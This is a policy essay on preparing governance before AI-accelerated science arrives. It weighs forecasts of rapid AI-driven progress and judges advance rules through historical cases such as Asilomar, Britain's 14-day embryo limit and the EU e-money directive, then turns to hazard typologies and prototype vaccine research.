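# Preparing governance before AI-accelerated science arrives

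## Why rules might have to come before the hazards

AI-accelerated science is research and invention that move much faster because AI systems do a large share of the work. It could bring better medicines and cheaper energy, but also new pathogens, weapons and industrial processes faster than anyone can study their dangers. Legislatures are slow by comparison. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis of possible AI futures by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that the European Union needed more than three years to pass the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, while the technology kept advancing.

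Governments usually pass a law only after a product has harmed people and an inquiry has reported. A government adopts an advance rule before the hazard exists or has spread. The case for advance rules is that AI might shorten the time it takes for a new product to appear and cause harm, but not the time it takes to complete an inquiry and pass a law.

### The claim that AI could compress a century into a decade

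MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the most detailed version of the claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably produce as much technological progress in less than ten years as the last hundred years did.

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin by comparing how fast human and AI research effort grow. Human effort grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of "AI researchers" grow 25-fold a year. That growth matters little while AI systems fall well short of human scientists. Once AI systems can collectively do almost all of the thinking that research requires, total research effort starts to grow at the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect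 that point within two decades and consider it plausible within one.

Doubling the number of researchers does not double the discoveries, because the easy ones are made first and people working in parallel get in each other's way. In the paper's growth model, which includes both effects, a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise at least 600-fold over the ten years, or close to doubling every year. The conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement, but effort still rises about ten-million-fold. The paper then rounds the requirement up to 1,000-fold and multiplies it by ten to allow for laboratories, equipment and slow experiments. By this arithmetic, the conservative scenario still supplies a thousand times the effort needed.

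A margin this wide leaves room for considerable error in the growth rates. It helps less if AI systems never match human researchers, or if physical work slows research by much more than the factor of ten that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume. They call a century of progress in a decade "more likely than not", but only if companies keep scaling AI and nobody agrees to slow down.

To show what a century of progress in a decade would mean for governments, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years 1925 to 2025 into ten. About 200 days then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Officials, committees and parliaments would not speed up to match. In a recent American example they give, the advisory meeting on emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced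 its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. At that pace of progress, the three years that the AI Act took would cover thirty years of development at the old rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of destructive technologies starts with engineered pathogens that spread faster than natural ones and resist treatment. It also includes swarms of tiny armed drones; one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. They expect heavily automated industry to make far larger nuclear arsenals possible. Atomically precise manufacturing, which builds materials by guiding individual molecules into place, might yield "mirrored" bacteria that human immune systems could hardly fight. The list includes peaceful technologies too, such as fusion power, which would heat the planet directly if used on a vast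 enough scale. Legislators can describe engineered pathogens and armed drones today because both extend things that already exist. Atomically precise manufacturing is much more speculative, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some dangers that nobody has yet thought of.

### What AI had done in science by late 2026

The best evidence of acceleration comes from mathematics, a field that needs no laboratory. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which it claimed progress on 372 problems. Its agents had produced them within weeks, and the average solution took as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning by publicly available models, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI had given its agents some 4,000 problems and did not say which ones they failed on.

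For weeks after the release, it was unclear how much of the work was correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Some of the work came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The Hindustan Times counted Lean proofs for 127 of 372 problems, while OpenAI's repository put the share of main results with such proofs at about 42%. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable and some to contain serious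 errors. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data.

Machine checking did not settle everything either. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with Lean code. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge team under Anders Hansen later showed that the code and the written paper do not match, though Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution. In late October OpenAI claimed a result on Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and a committee of physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month. When the committee released it, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argued in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI had badly overstated what the work achieves.

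Mathematicians may need years to sort through all this, even though results are easiest to check in their field. A regulator judging several hundred claims about new toxins or drone designs would have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs.

A smaller and more disputed case comes from biology. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its agents had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that about 950 agents searched genetic databases for 21 hours and narrowed the candidates to 20, which Anthropic says would take an experienced scientist weeks or months. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his group had studied the same system for four years and had shared key findings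 with Claude while using it for their own work. Anthropic denies that it trained Claude on users' conversations, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used Rodríguez Mestre's unpublished research.

Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. AI cut the search for it from weeks to a day, but the experiments that would show whether it can edit genes still have to be done, and they can go only as fast as laboratory work allows.

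### Why the effect could be slower, and how far forecasts differ

That delay is the main reason to doubt that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, are enthusiastic about automated research but still treat physical experiment as the slowest step in many fields. AI helps there by searching old results and improving the design of the next test, and robots could eventually do more of the lab work. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a machine that discovered new facts about yeast genes by running its own experiments, and Eve, which did similar work in early drug discovery. According to King, engineers can now automate each component of science, but joining the components into one system that reasons, experiments and revises its beliefs remains an unsolved problem.

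MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields. Mathematics, computing and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still, and an enormous supply of AI reasoning would let scientists choose far better experiments. This is a strong argument about total progress, but a government worried about pathogens needs to know how fast pathogen research will go, which it can't infer from a high average. Hazards that depend on designs and software may well come early, while those that need years of laboratory work may come later.

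Predictions about AI differ widely too. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for the first general AI system was mid-2030 in February 2025. By July 2026 it had moved to October 2032. The Nobel Turing Challenge aims to build machines that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and King considers it ahead of schedule. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey in which 36% of a small panel of European experts expected AI to have transformative effects on society within two decades, and 18% expected extreme risks. These figures concern different questions, so they give only a rough sense of the spread. Even so, a government that waits for experts to agree may not act until events have settled the question.

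### The timing dilemma

Planning under this kind of uncertainty is called anticipatory governance. David Guston, a scholar of science policy, defines it as the institutional capacity to manage emerging technologies and their effects on society while effective intervention is still possible. Ojanen and colleagues, who summarise his definition, stress that the aim is to be able to respond, which doesn't require predicting the future with certainty. Anticipatory governance includes foresight, the organised study of possible futures, and a readiness to change course as evidence comes in.

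Governments deciding when to regulate a technology face the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology in the early 1980s. Early on, a government does not know what the technology will do or whom it will hurt, but by the time it knows, the technology is already built into industries and habits, and the government has much less power to change anything.

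An analysis by the Centre for Future Generations criticises how long the EU's AI Act took to pass, but also warns that the Act may be premature and could commit the EU to a path that does not fit the way AI develops. Better drafting may not be enough to solve this problem. Ojanen and colleagues found broad agreement among a panel of 29 experts that a law's ability to last depends more on enforcement and practical implementation than on its scope or technical detail. The panel was small and included hardly anyone from industry, so this is thin evidence, but it suggests that preparation involves more than writing rules.

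### The instruments

Governments have several tools for acting before they know enough, and most of them concern when a rule takes effect or who may change it. Three terms help describe them. An indicator is a quantity or event that somebody watches. A trigger is an indicator together with the level or finding at which a rule takes effect. Lead time is the time from when the trigger is met until the protection works.

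| Instrument | What it does | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional rule | The legislature adopts it now, and it takes effect only once a stated condition holds | An indicator, and a body able to read it |
| Broad drafting | Names a use, purpose or effect (a technology-neutral rule), or a result to achieve (an outcome-based rule), so that the text also fits techniques nobody has invented yet | Someone with authority to say how the words apply to a new case |
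| Delegated power | Lets officials make rules or orders later, within limits the legislature sets | Technical advice, and an expiry date or review as a check |
| Standing technology assessment | Keeps specialists at work on the likely effects of new technologies and reports to lawmakers | A rule or power that its findings can set in motion |
| Sunset clause, review clause | A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it; a review clause requires a fresh look and leaves the law in force meanwhile | New evidence, which somebody must have a duty to gather |
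| No-regret preparation | Repays its cost even if the feared hazard never arrives | Very little |

A hypothetical case shows how the pieces depend on each other. Suppose a legislature fears that desktop DNA printers could one day let a lone buyer assemble a dangerous virus. It passes a law that requires a licence once such a machine can produce a complete viral genome without expert help. Somebody then has to notice the first convincing demonstration and decide whether it is genuine, which is the task that overwhelmed mathematicians in October 2026. The law's wording has to cover a machine that uses a different chemistry. Officials also need the power to write the licence terms, because the legislature cannot know them in advance.

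Lead time also matters. If the licensing office needs a year to open and the machines spread in three months, the law will take effect too late to do much. The legislature can tie the trigger to an earlier warning sign, but it will then act on weaker evidence and raise more false alarms. Where to set the trigger therefore depends partly on how fast AI is progressing. If no such machine appears within ten years, the legislature can use a review to repeal or rewrite the law.

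No-regret preparations cover part of the gap in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stocks of advanced protective equipment, systems that detect new pathogens, and far-ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. All three can be prepared without knowing which virus is coming or who will make it, and they would also be useful in a natural epidemic. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that some decisions can wait until better AI advisers exist, but stockpiling is poorly suited to delay because factories need time to make the equipment.

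## How to judge an advance rule: three past attempts

Scientists and governments have written rules for a technology before it arrived, and some of those rules are old enough to judge. Five questions test a rule better than asking only whether a disaster followed.

1. Was the rule in force before the hazard existed or had spread?
2. Did the expected technology arrive? Legislators can prepare for something that comes decades later or never comes.
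3. Did the rule fit the technology that did arrive? The wording may name the wrong product or miss a close substitute.
4. Did people obey it? Obedience means more if somebody had both the means and a reason to break the rule.
5. What did it cost? The bill includes research that nobody did and trust that the rule-makers lost, as well as money.

### Why the record is hard to read

Suppose a government bans a kind of experiment and no accident follows. The ban may have prevented one, but the experiment may also have been harmless, or nobody may have known how to do it yet. Judging the ban fairly therefore requires other evidence, such as tests that measured the danger or an occasion when somebody could have broken the rule and chose not to.

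The choice of cases is a problem too. Jimenez and colleagues name recombinant DNA, IVF and gene editing as times when science rebuilt its institutions around a new technology, and all three are famous stories from biology. Rules that failed quietly, or that covered inventions that never arrived, get less attention. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats historical experience as proper evidence for policy, alongside modelling and simulation. That is reasonable, but a handful of remembered cases can only show how advance rules succeed or fail, not how often. The European Union's first Electronic Money Directive helps to balance the sample, because few people outside the payments industry remember it. Deep-seabed mining, blinding laser weapons and pandemic planning are further cases from outside the laboratory.

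### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, making recombinant DNA. Some researchers worried that new genes might turn laboratory bacteria into novel pathogens (Michigan Public, 2025). The worry was natural because the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, has relatives that live in the human gut.

In July 1974 a group of prominent scientists led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to observe a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

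In February 1975 about 150 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, California, to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Researchers could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones required sealed rooms, or bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous would have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding.

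The scientists at Asilomar knew that their risk estimates were guesses and asked for regular reassessment. In one set of later experiments, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most recombinant work needed no special approval. This is an early example of what is now called planned adaptation, in which rule-makers promise in advance to re-examine a rule and organise a search for evidence.

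No epidemic came out of a recombinant DNA laboratory in those years, but the tests that justified loosening the guidelines also suggest that there was little to prevent. The case is better evidence for starting strict, measuring the risk, and then relaxing the rules than for the claim that the rules averted a disaster. NIH also only had to loosen the guidelines, which was easier than tightening them because researchers wanted looser rules and welcomed the evidence for them. Nobody knows whether NIH could have tightened the guidelines as smoothly if the mice in the tests had fallen ill.

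A small group made these decisions, and the organisers limited the subject to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. NIH's guidelines bound only institutions that took its money, so private companies followed them by choice. Alexander Capron, who attended, told Michigan Public that the meeting was called because of the dangers, but that the participants were mostly excited about doing the work. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which he thinks wins public acquiescence for a while and breeds distrust later. His interpretation of fifty years of history is hard to test, but if he is right, the harm Asilomar did would not appear in any laboratory's safety record. GMWatch, a group critical of genetic engineering, quotes two critics who make the same complaint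 more bluntly, saying the meeting set the precedent that scientists would regulate themselves.

The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 seem to have taken such criticism seriously. It began with a mock burial of the 1975 conference, in which some 75 people gathered on the beach and threw sand into a pit, according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. More than 300 people attended the meeting, about twice as many as in 1975, though a participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter counted himself among only a few Africans. The agenda was also much wider. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists five themes:

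- research on pathogens, and biological weapons;
- the meeting point of AI and biotechnology;
- synthetic cells;
- the use of biotechnology beyond its conventional limits, in bodies and environments;
- ways of framing biotechnology's future.

The 1975 participants discussed one technique and left with one set of recommendations. The 2025 participants issued no joint statement, which Bossu (2025) criticizes in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*. Instead, they produced 27 separate "entreaties," which Rice University has archived. Each needed the support of only 10% of attendees, or roughly thirty people. The 2025 meeting was broader, which made it harder to accuse of being a closed club but gave participants far more to disagree about.

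### Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in 1978. The technique also gave scientists human embryos to study. A government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a limit on this research in 1984, and Parliament enacted it in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The Act bars scientists from keeping a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. This streak is a line of cells that marks where the body will take shape. After it forms, an embryo can normally no longer split into twins.

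Warnock conceded that another number was possible, but she wanted one that an inspector could check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying, "Everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." An inspector can check the limit with a calendar and the laboratory's records, without having to settle when a human life begins. The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to do the checking. The HFEA began work in 1991 and licenses both fertility clinics and embryo research. The limit was also a political bargain that gave scientists legal permission for early research and those uneasy about it a firm stopping point.

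For about 25 years, however, the limit held mainly because laboratories could rarely keep embryos alive for much more than a week. Compliance in that period is almost no evidence that the rule worked, because following it didn't require scientists to give up any work they could have done.

The real test of the 14-day limit came in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York reported that they had grown embryos for 12 to 13 days. Both stopped before day 14, although at least some of the embryos might have survived longer. The New York team's decision is the stronger evidence of the limit's influence, because British law did not bind the team and US federal law set no such limit. By then the limit had spread into professional guidelines and the laws of other countries. This is good evidence that a rule written decades in advance shaped what people did once they had a choice.

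The same experiments gave scientists a reason to want a longer limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines scientists in many countries follow, removed embryo culture beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work. In November 2024 the HFEA concluded that the law should change and proposed a 28-day limit. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that favours extension, reported the proposal in *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

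The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, reports that supporters of a longer limit say it would help to explain pregnancy loss and congenital disorders. The Progress Educational Trust adds that the present limit discourages work well short of day 14, because researchers find it harder to get permission and funding for projects that come near the line. Parliament could hardly have measured such an effect when it passed the 1990 Act. The charity's claim is plausible, but the charity has taken a side in the debate.

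Some opponents of extending the 14-day limit reject all embryo research. Others accept the current limit but think scientists should learn more from the first 14 days before asking for longer, a position the HFEA considered and rejected. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* reports on a public dialogue in which 70 people spent 15 hours in meetings and other activities, and most backed some extension or modification. After that much time on the subject, the participants' views may have differed from those of the wider public.

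Britain still had the 14-day limit in early December 2026. The Nuffield Council had begun a large review to inform a change in the law, and in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research* it promised a final report for mid-2026. HFEA minutes (2026) later gave autumn as the expected date, but the report appears not to have come out by the start of December. In July, during a House of Lords exchange about extra treatments that clinics sell alongside IVF, the government said it was considering "a range of proposed reforms" to fertility regulation but made no commitment on embryo research (Westminster Brief, *IVF Treatment*).

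The number is hard to change because it is in the Act itself. Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, reminded the Lords that Parliament has updated the Act by statute only once, in 2008 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She suggested letting ministers extend the limit by statutory instrument, an order made under powers that an Act delegates. Ministers have already used regulations to change how long clinics may store eggs, sperm and embryos, according to the HFEA's briefing for the same debate, *House of Lords debate* (2026). Deech's proposal would make the limit easier to correct, but it would also weaken the assurance that persuaded doubters to accept the research, since a minister could change the limit without a new Act.

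Elsewhere, the 14-day limit has stayed in place even when the surrounding law has changed. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos solely for research, which Dutch law had forbidden. The new law still requires researchers to stop at 14 days, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026).

The 14-day limit works badly for the models scientists can now build from human stem cells to imitate the early stages of an embryo. A model has no day of fertilisation to count from and may start at what would be a later stage. Deech told the Lords that these models might come close to being real embryos, and that a voluntary code written in Cambridge covers them for now. Warnock's committee foresaw that scientists would keep embryos for longer, but had no reason to foresee embryo-like objects made without fertilisation.

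### The EU's first Electronic Money Directive

In September 2000 the European Union adopted a directive on businesses that issue electronic money. Member states must write a directive into their own national laws. Electronic money is prepaid value that a customer keeps on a card, on a phone or in an online account and spends like cash. EUbusiness gives as examples the web service PayPal and two cards that people loaded with money for small purchases, Proton in Belgium and Chipknip in the Netherlands.

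The risk was that customers would lose the money they had paid in if an issuer failed. Legislators therefore created a special licence, lighter than a bank's, that required issuers to hold at least €1 million in starting capital and limited them to little besides issuing electronic money. Some products were already on sale in 2000, so the directive came early in the market's life but did not precede it.

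The European Commission (2008), the EU's executive, wrote that electronic money was "still far from delivering" the benefits that legislators had expected eight years before. According to a document on EU Monitor, there were few fully licensed issuers, they had issued little money, and many people came to see the capital requirement as too high. The trade publication Electronic Payments International also reported that the definition of electronic money was unclear. It was hard to say, for example, whether prepaid phone credit counted once customers could spend it on other companies' services. Proton and Chipknip had both closed by early 2015, while online accounts lasted.

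It is uncertain how much of this was the directive's fault. The Commission relied heavily on consultation with people in the industry, who had an interest in lighter rules, and it was arguing for a replacement. Shoppers who already had cash and debit cards might have ignored prepaid cards under any law. Still, a requirement to hold €1 million would deter a small company, and a firm could comply by staying out of the market. High compliance is therefore weak evidence in the directive's favour, and so is the absence of a large wave of failed issuers, since there were so few issuers.

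The directive itself required a review in light of market developments, and on that basis the European Commission opened an evaluation in January 2005. A staff paper in July 2006 found that some provisions seemed to have hindered the market, but suggested waiting until the EU had finished a broader law on payment services. The Commission proposed a replacement in 2008, and the EU adopted it in 2009. The new directive cut the required starting capital to €350,000 and let issuers run other businesses.

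Member states had until April 2011 to apply the new directive, more than six years after the evaluation began, and most missed the deadline. By November 2012, 23 of the 27 had fully written it into national law. The Commission was due to report on the directive that month but, according to a Commission summary, postponed the report because there was too little experience to study. The delay did little harm because the old rules erred towards caution in a small market. If the old rules had been too weak for a dangerous product, the same timetable would have left people unprotected for years.

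### The three cases compared

| Question | Recombinant DNA | 14-day embryo limit | Electronic Money Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force before the hazard? | Yes, though the feared hazard proved small | Yes, by about 25 years | Partly; products were already on sale |
| Did the expected technology arrive? | Yes, quickly | Yes, in 2016 | Only in part; prepaid cards faded |
| Did the rule fit? | Too strict at first, then corrected | Yes for embryos, poorly for stem-cell models | Poorly |
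| Did people obey? | Largely, with funding at stake | Yes, including when they could have gone further | Probably, but few firms took part |
| What did it cost? | Delayed experiments and, on Hurlbut's account, public trust | Research after day 14 and some before it | Probably some lost competition and new products |

The embryo limit comes out best, largely because it governs an act that an inspector can date, whatever equipment a laboratory uses. The directive tied its conditions to a product and a type of company, both of which changed. The limit and the NIH guidelines also applied to people who were easier to govern than those involved in most hazards. They covered a few hundred or a few thousand professionals who cared about their reputations and needed a licence or a grant, while a lone buyer with a DNA printer needs neither a licence nor a grant.

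None of the three rules had to prevent a real, severe hazard. Recombinant DNA proved safer than its inventors feared, the objection to research on older embryos is moral, and little electronic money was at risk. These cases can show whether people wrote a rule in time, followed it and corrected it, but not whether it would have stopped someone determined to cause harm.

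## Deciding what can be specified without knowing the technology

Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research lasted partly because Parliament specified the prohibited act, the licensing requirement and the inspecting body, but not laboratory methods. A legislature worried about a technology that nobody has yet described can likewise settle the parts of a rule that do not depend on the invention and leave the rest open.

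### The six parts of a rule

A working rule against a dangerous technology has to answer six questions:

- What harm should it prevent?
- Whose behaviour does it control?
- Which ingredients, equipment or services do those people need?
- What warning sign would show that the danger is close?
- What will officials do when they see the sign?
- Which authority is in charge?

The authority is the easiest part to settle early. An office with a budget, a head and the legal right to demand information is useful whether the danger comes from a disease or a machine. Legislators can also define the harm by its effects. A law about any infection that passes between people and kills more than 1% of those infected would cover a natural virus, an engineered one and a bacterium unlike any that exists today.

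Legislators can write about half of the response in advance. Officials facing an unfamiliar danger will probably want to stop sales, close a site, order tests and pay for urgent research, so a law can give them those powers now, but it can't set a safe exposure limit for a chemical that doesn't exist yet. Legislators can give only rough answers about who will use a new technology and what warning sign to watch for. They may guess that only specialist laboratories will manage a new technique at first, and they can name a worrying ability, such as making a working virus without expert help, before they know which machine will provide it.

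Ingredients and equipment come last because they depend most on the invention. Until physicists discovered nuclear fission, nobody had a reason to control uranium.

A rule written before the technology is known mostly binds the government. It sets out who must act and what they may do, and leaves companies' duties until somebody can describe them. This order is sensible because a company cannot obey a rule about an unnamed product, but it gives officials powers whose eventual use the legislature cannot foresee.

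### Sorting unknown technologies by how they cause harm

Planners need categories more specific than "harm". In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether scientific progress could produce an invention that would devastate civilisation unless governments became far better at policing and cooperating. He leaves the question open and sorts possible inventions into four kinds by how the damage comes about, so planners can use his categories without knowing what the invention is.

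| How the harm comes about | Bostrom's illustration | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups gain the power of mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery | Control of the ingredients, if they are scarce; otherwise police who can stop people before they act |
| A few powerful actors, mostly states, gain a strong reason to use destructive power | Nuclear arsenals that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Agreements between states that somebody can enforce |
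| Very many people each do slight damage because it pays them | A climate so sensitive that emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C | Ordinary regulation, with penalties after the fact, in enough countries |
| People who think they are being careful set off a danger they had missed | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into another form of matter | More risk assessment before first use |

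The categories help most in deciding whose behaviour to control. A treaty between governments does little to stop a student who can build a bomb at home. Searching homes does nothing to reduce the danger when two governments each fear the other will strike first.

Bostrom's examples suggest how to describe a danger in numbers without naming a technique. He imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. A legislature could therefore set a threshold by a team's size, its skill, the time it needs and the number of people it could kill.

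Careful people can miss a danger, as American scientists did in 1954 when they tested a new type of hydrogen bomb. They expected an explosion equal to 6 megatons of TNT, or 8 at most, because they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not take part in the reaction. It did, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Any safety rule that relied on the designers' own estimate would have failed, which is a reason to let an authority demand a second opinion even when it does not know what the mistake might be.

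Bostrom is concerned with catastrophes that kill at least 15% of the world's population or cut world economic output by more than half for over a decade. He considers equally extreme remedies: surveillance thorough enough to catch almost anyone preparing an attack, and a global authority able to make states cooperate. He admits that a despot could use either, and that even a surveillance system kept on standby would carry some of that risk.

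But his argument about timing also applies to much milder measures. He writes that protection may have to work within hours or days of a danger becoming obvious, while building a surveillance system or negotiating an agreement takes years. Some of his own suggestions are modest. Governments could require background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories, and could arrange for a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a DNA printer. The second measure would deal with much of the danger from desktop DNA printers before anyone had built one capable enough to be dangerous.

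A technology can move from one category to another. Bostrom expects some dangerous inventions to need special equipment and training for several years before ordinary people can use them. Screening laboratory staff could work well during those years but be nearly useless afterwards, so officials would have to reclassify the technology as it became cheaper and easier to use.

### What to prepare now and what to leave until later

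No government can prepare for every row of the table at once. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a test for choosing what to prepare for. They start from the sceptical argument that advanced AI will be so good at solving problems that people should leave the problems to it. They accept this in some cases. For example, if AI will soon search for new drugs far faster than people can, extra searching by hand today adds little.

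They would prepare now for problems that will arrive before AI can help with them, as new weapons of mass destruction easily could, and for problems where the chance to act will close before AI can help. Chances to act can close for several reasons. Countries are settling norms about autonomous weapons, and those norms may affect how many drones they build later. Institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and better AI would not necessarily shorten the talks much. Rivals may also accept a fair bargain while neither knows who will come out ahead, but the eventual winner would have no reason to offer one.

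Nanotechnology is their example of something to leave until later. They expect it to come late in a period of rapid progress, when much better advice should be available, so they see limited value in preparing for it now. They would still like a few people to become experts in it, because it could affect other problems.

The test is useful, but it requires forecasting the order in which technologies will arrive, and forecasts of AI progress already disagree by many years. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe synthetic biology as one possible route to atomically precise manufacturing, the most ambitious form of nanotechnology. If that route proves quickest, a danger that a government had postponed dealing with could come out of a biology laboratory quite early. Someone who doubts that AI will ever give good policy advice should also postpone less than MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend. Training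 a few specialists is an inexpensive precaution against both misjudging the order of arrival and waiting for AI advice that never becomes good.

### Preparing for a family of viruses

Vaccine research provides the best evidence that people can prepare for a danger they have not identified. Viruses belong to families whose members resemble one another. In prototype-pathogen research, scientists study one or two members of a family closely to learn which part of the virus a vaccine should imitate. When an unknown member of that family appears, they adapt that work to develop a vaccine against it.

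This happened with COVID-19. MERS, a related coronavirus first found in people in 2012, has a spike protein on its surface that changes shape as the virus enters a cell. Antibodies work best against the shape it has before entry. Before the pandemic, researchers found that two small alterations would hold the MERS spike in that shape. When Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used the equivalent ones in their vaccines. Regulators first authorised both vaccines that December.

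It is hard to say how many months the work on MERS saved. Governments also saved time by paying for factories before the trials had finished, and the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, which left out the alterations, was first authorised in the same month. But the Oxford team had prepared on MERS differently, and had already given people a MERS vaccine built on the same harmless carrier virus. The world was also lucky that the new virus belonged to a family scientists had been studying.

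The World Health Organization uses the name Disease X for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership of governments and philanthropies that funds vaccines, tries to prepare for it through prototype research on whole viral families. CEPI's plan for 2027 to 2031 also calls for access to factories that can make one to two billion doses, according to Premium Times' *CEPI seeks $2.5bn to prevent future pandemic devastation*.

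CEPI's work serves the 100 Days Mission, which began in 2021. The mission aims to have safe and affordable tests, treatments and vaccines ready to deploy worldwide within 100 days of a pandemic threat being identified, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026). CEPI cites modelling which suggests that having COVID-19 vaccines within 100 days could have saved more than eight million lives. That figure appears in a funding appeal and concerns a vaccine that worked, and there is no guarantee that one will work in the next pandemic.

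The mission is well short of its target. In January, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) judged 100 days "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding had fallen again, most steeply for treatments, and the United States had closed a vaccine programme and a network of antiviral research centres. The United States had also cancelled more than $700 million for a bird flu vaccine, and CEPI replaced $54.3 million of it, according to Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026). In February, CEPI was still seeking $2.5 billion of the $3.6 billion its new plan costs. CEPI (2026) announced in September that Norway and Britain had together pledged up to $240 million, about a tenth of the gap. The secretariat that monitors the mission closes in March 2027.

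An Ebola outbreak has since shown which steps prototype research can speed up. In May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which had no vaccine, although its better-known relative, the Zaire virus, did. A vaccine designed for Bundibugyo quickly reached human trials, entering them by 23 July, as Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026) reported. The trial to find out whether vaccines protect people began only in late October, however, and started with the Zaire vaccine. The first vaccine made for Bundibugyo joined on 30 November, by which time Congo had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026).

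The 100 days, counted from the declaration, had run out by early September at the latest. This is a harsh test, since nobody had claimed that the mission was ready. Still, scientists knew the Ebola family well, which gave them a candidate vaccine within three months but no proof that it worked. Preparing for the family would have saved more time if somebody had already taken a Bundibugyo vaccine through early safety trials.

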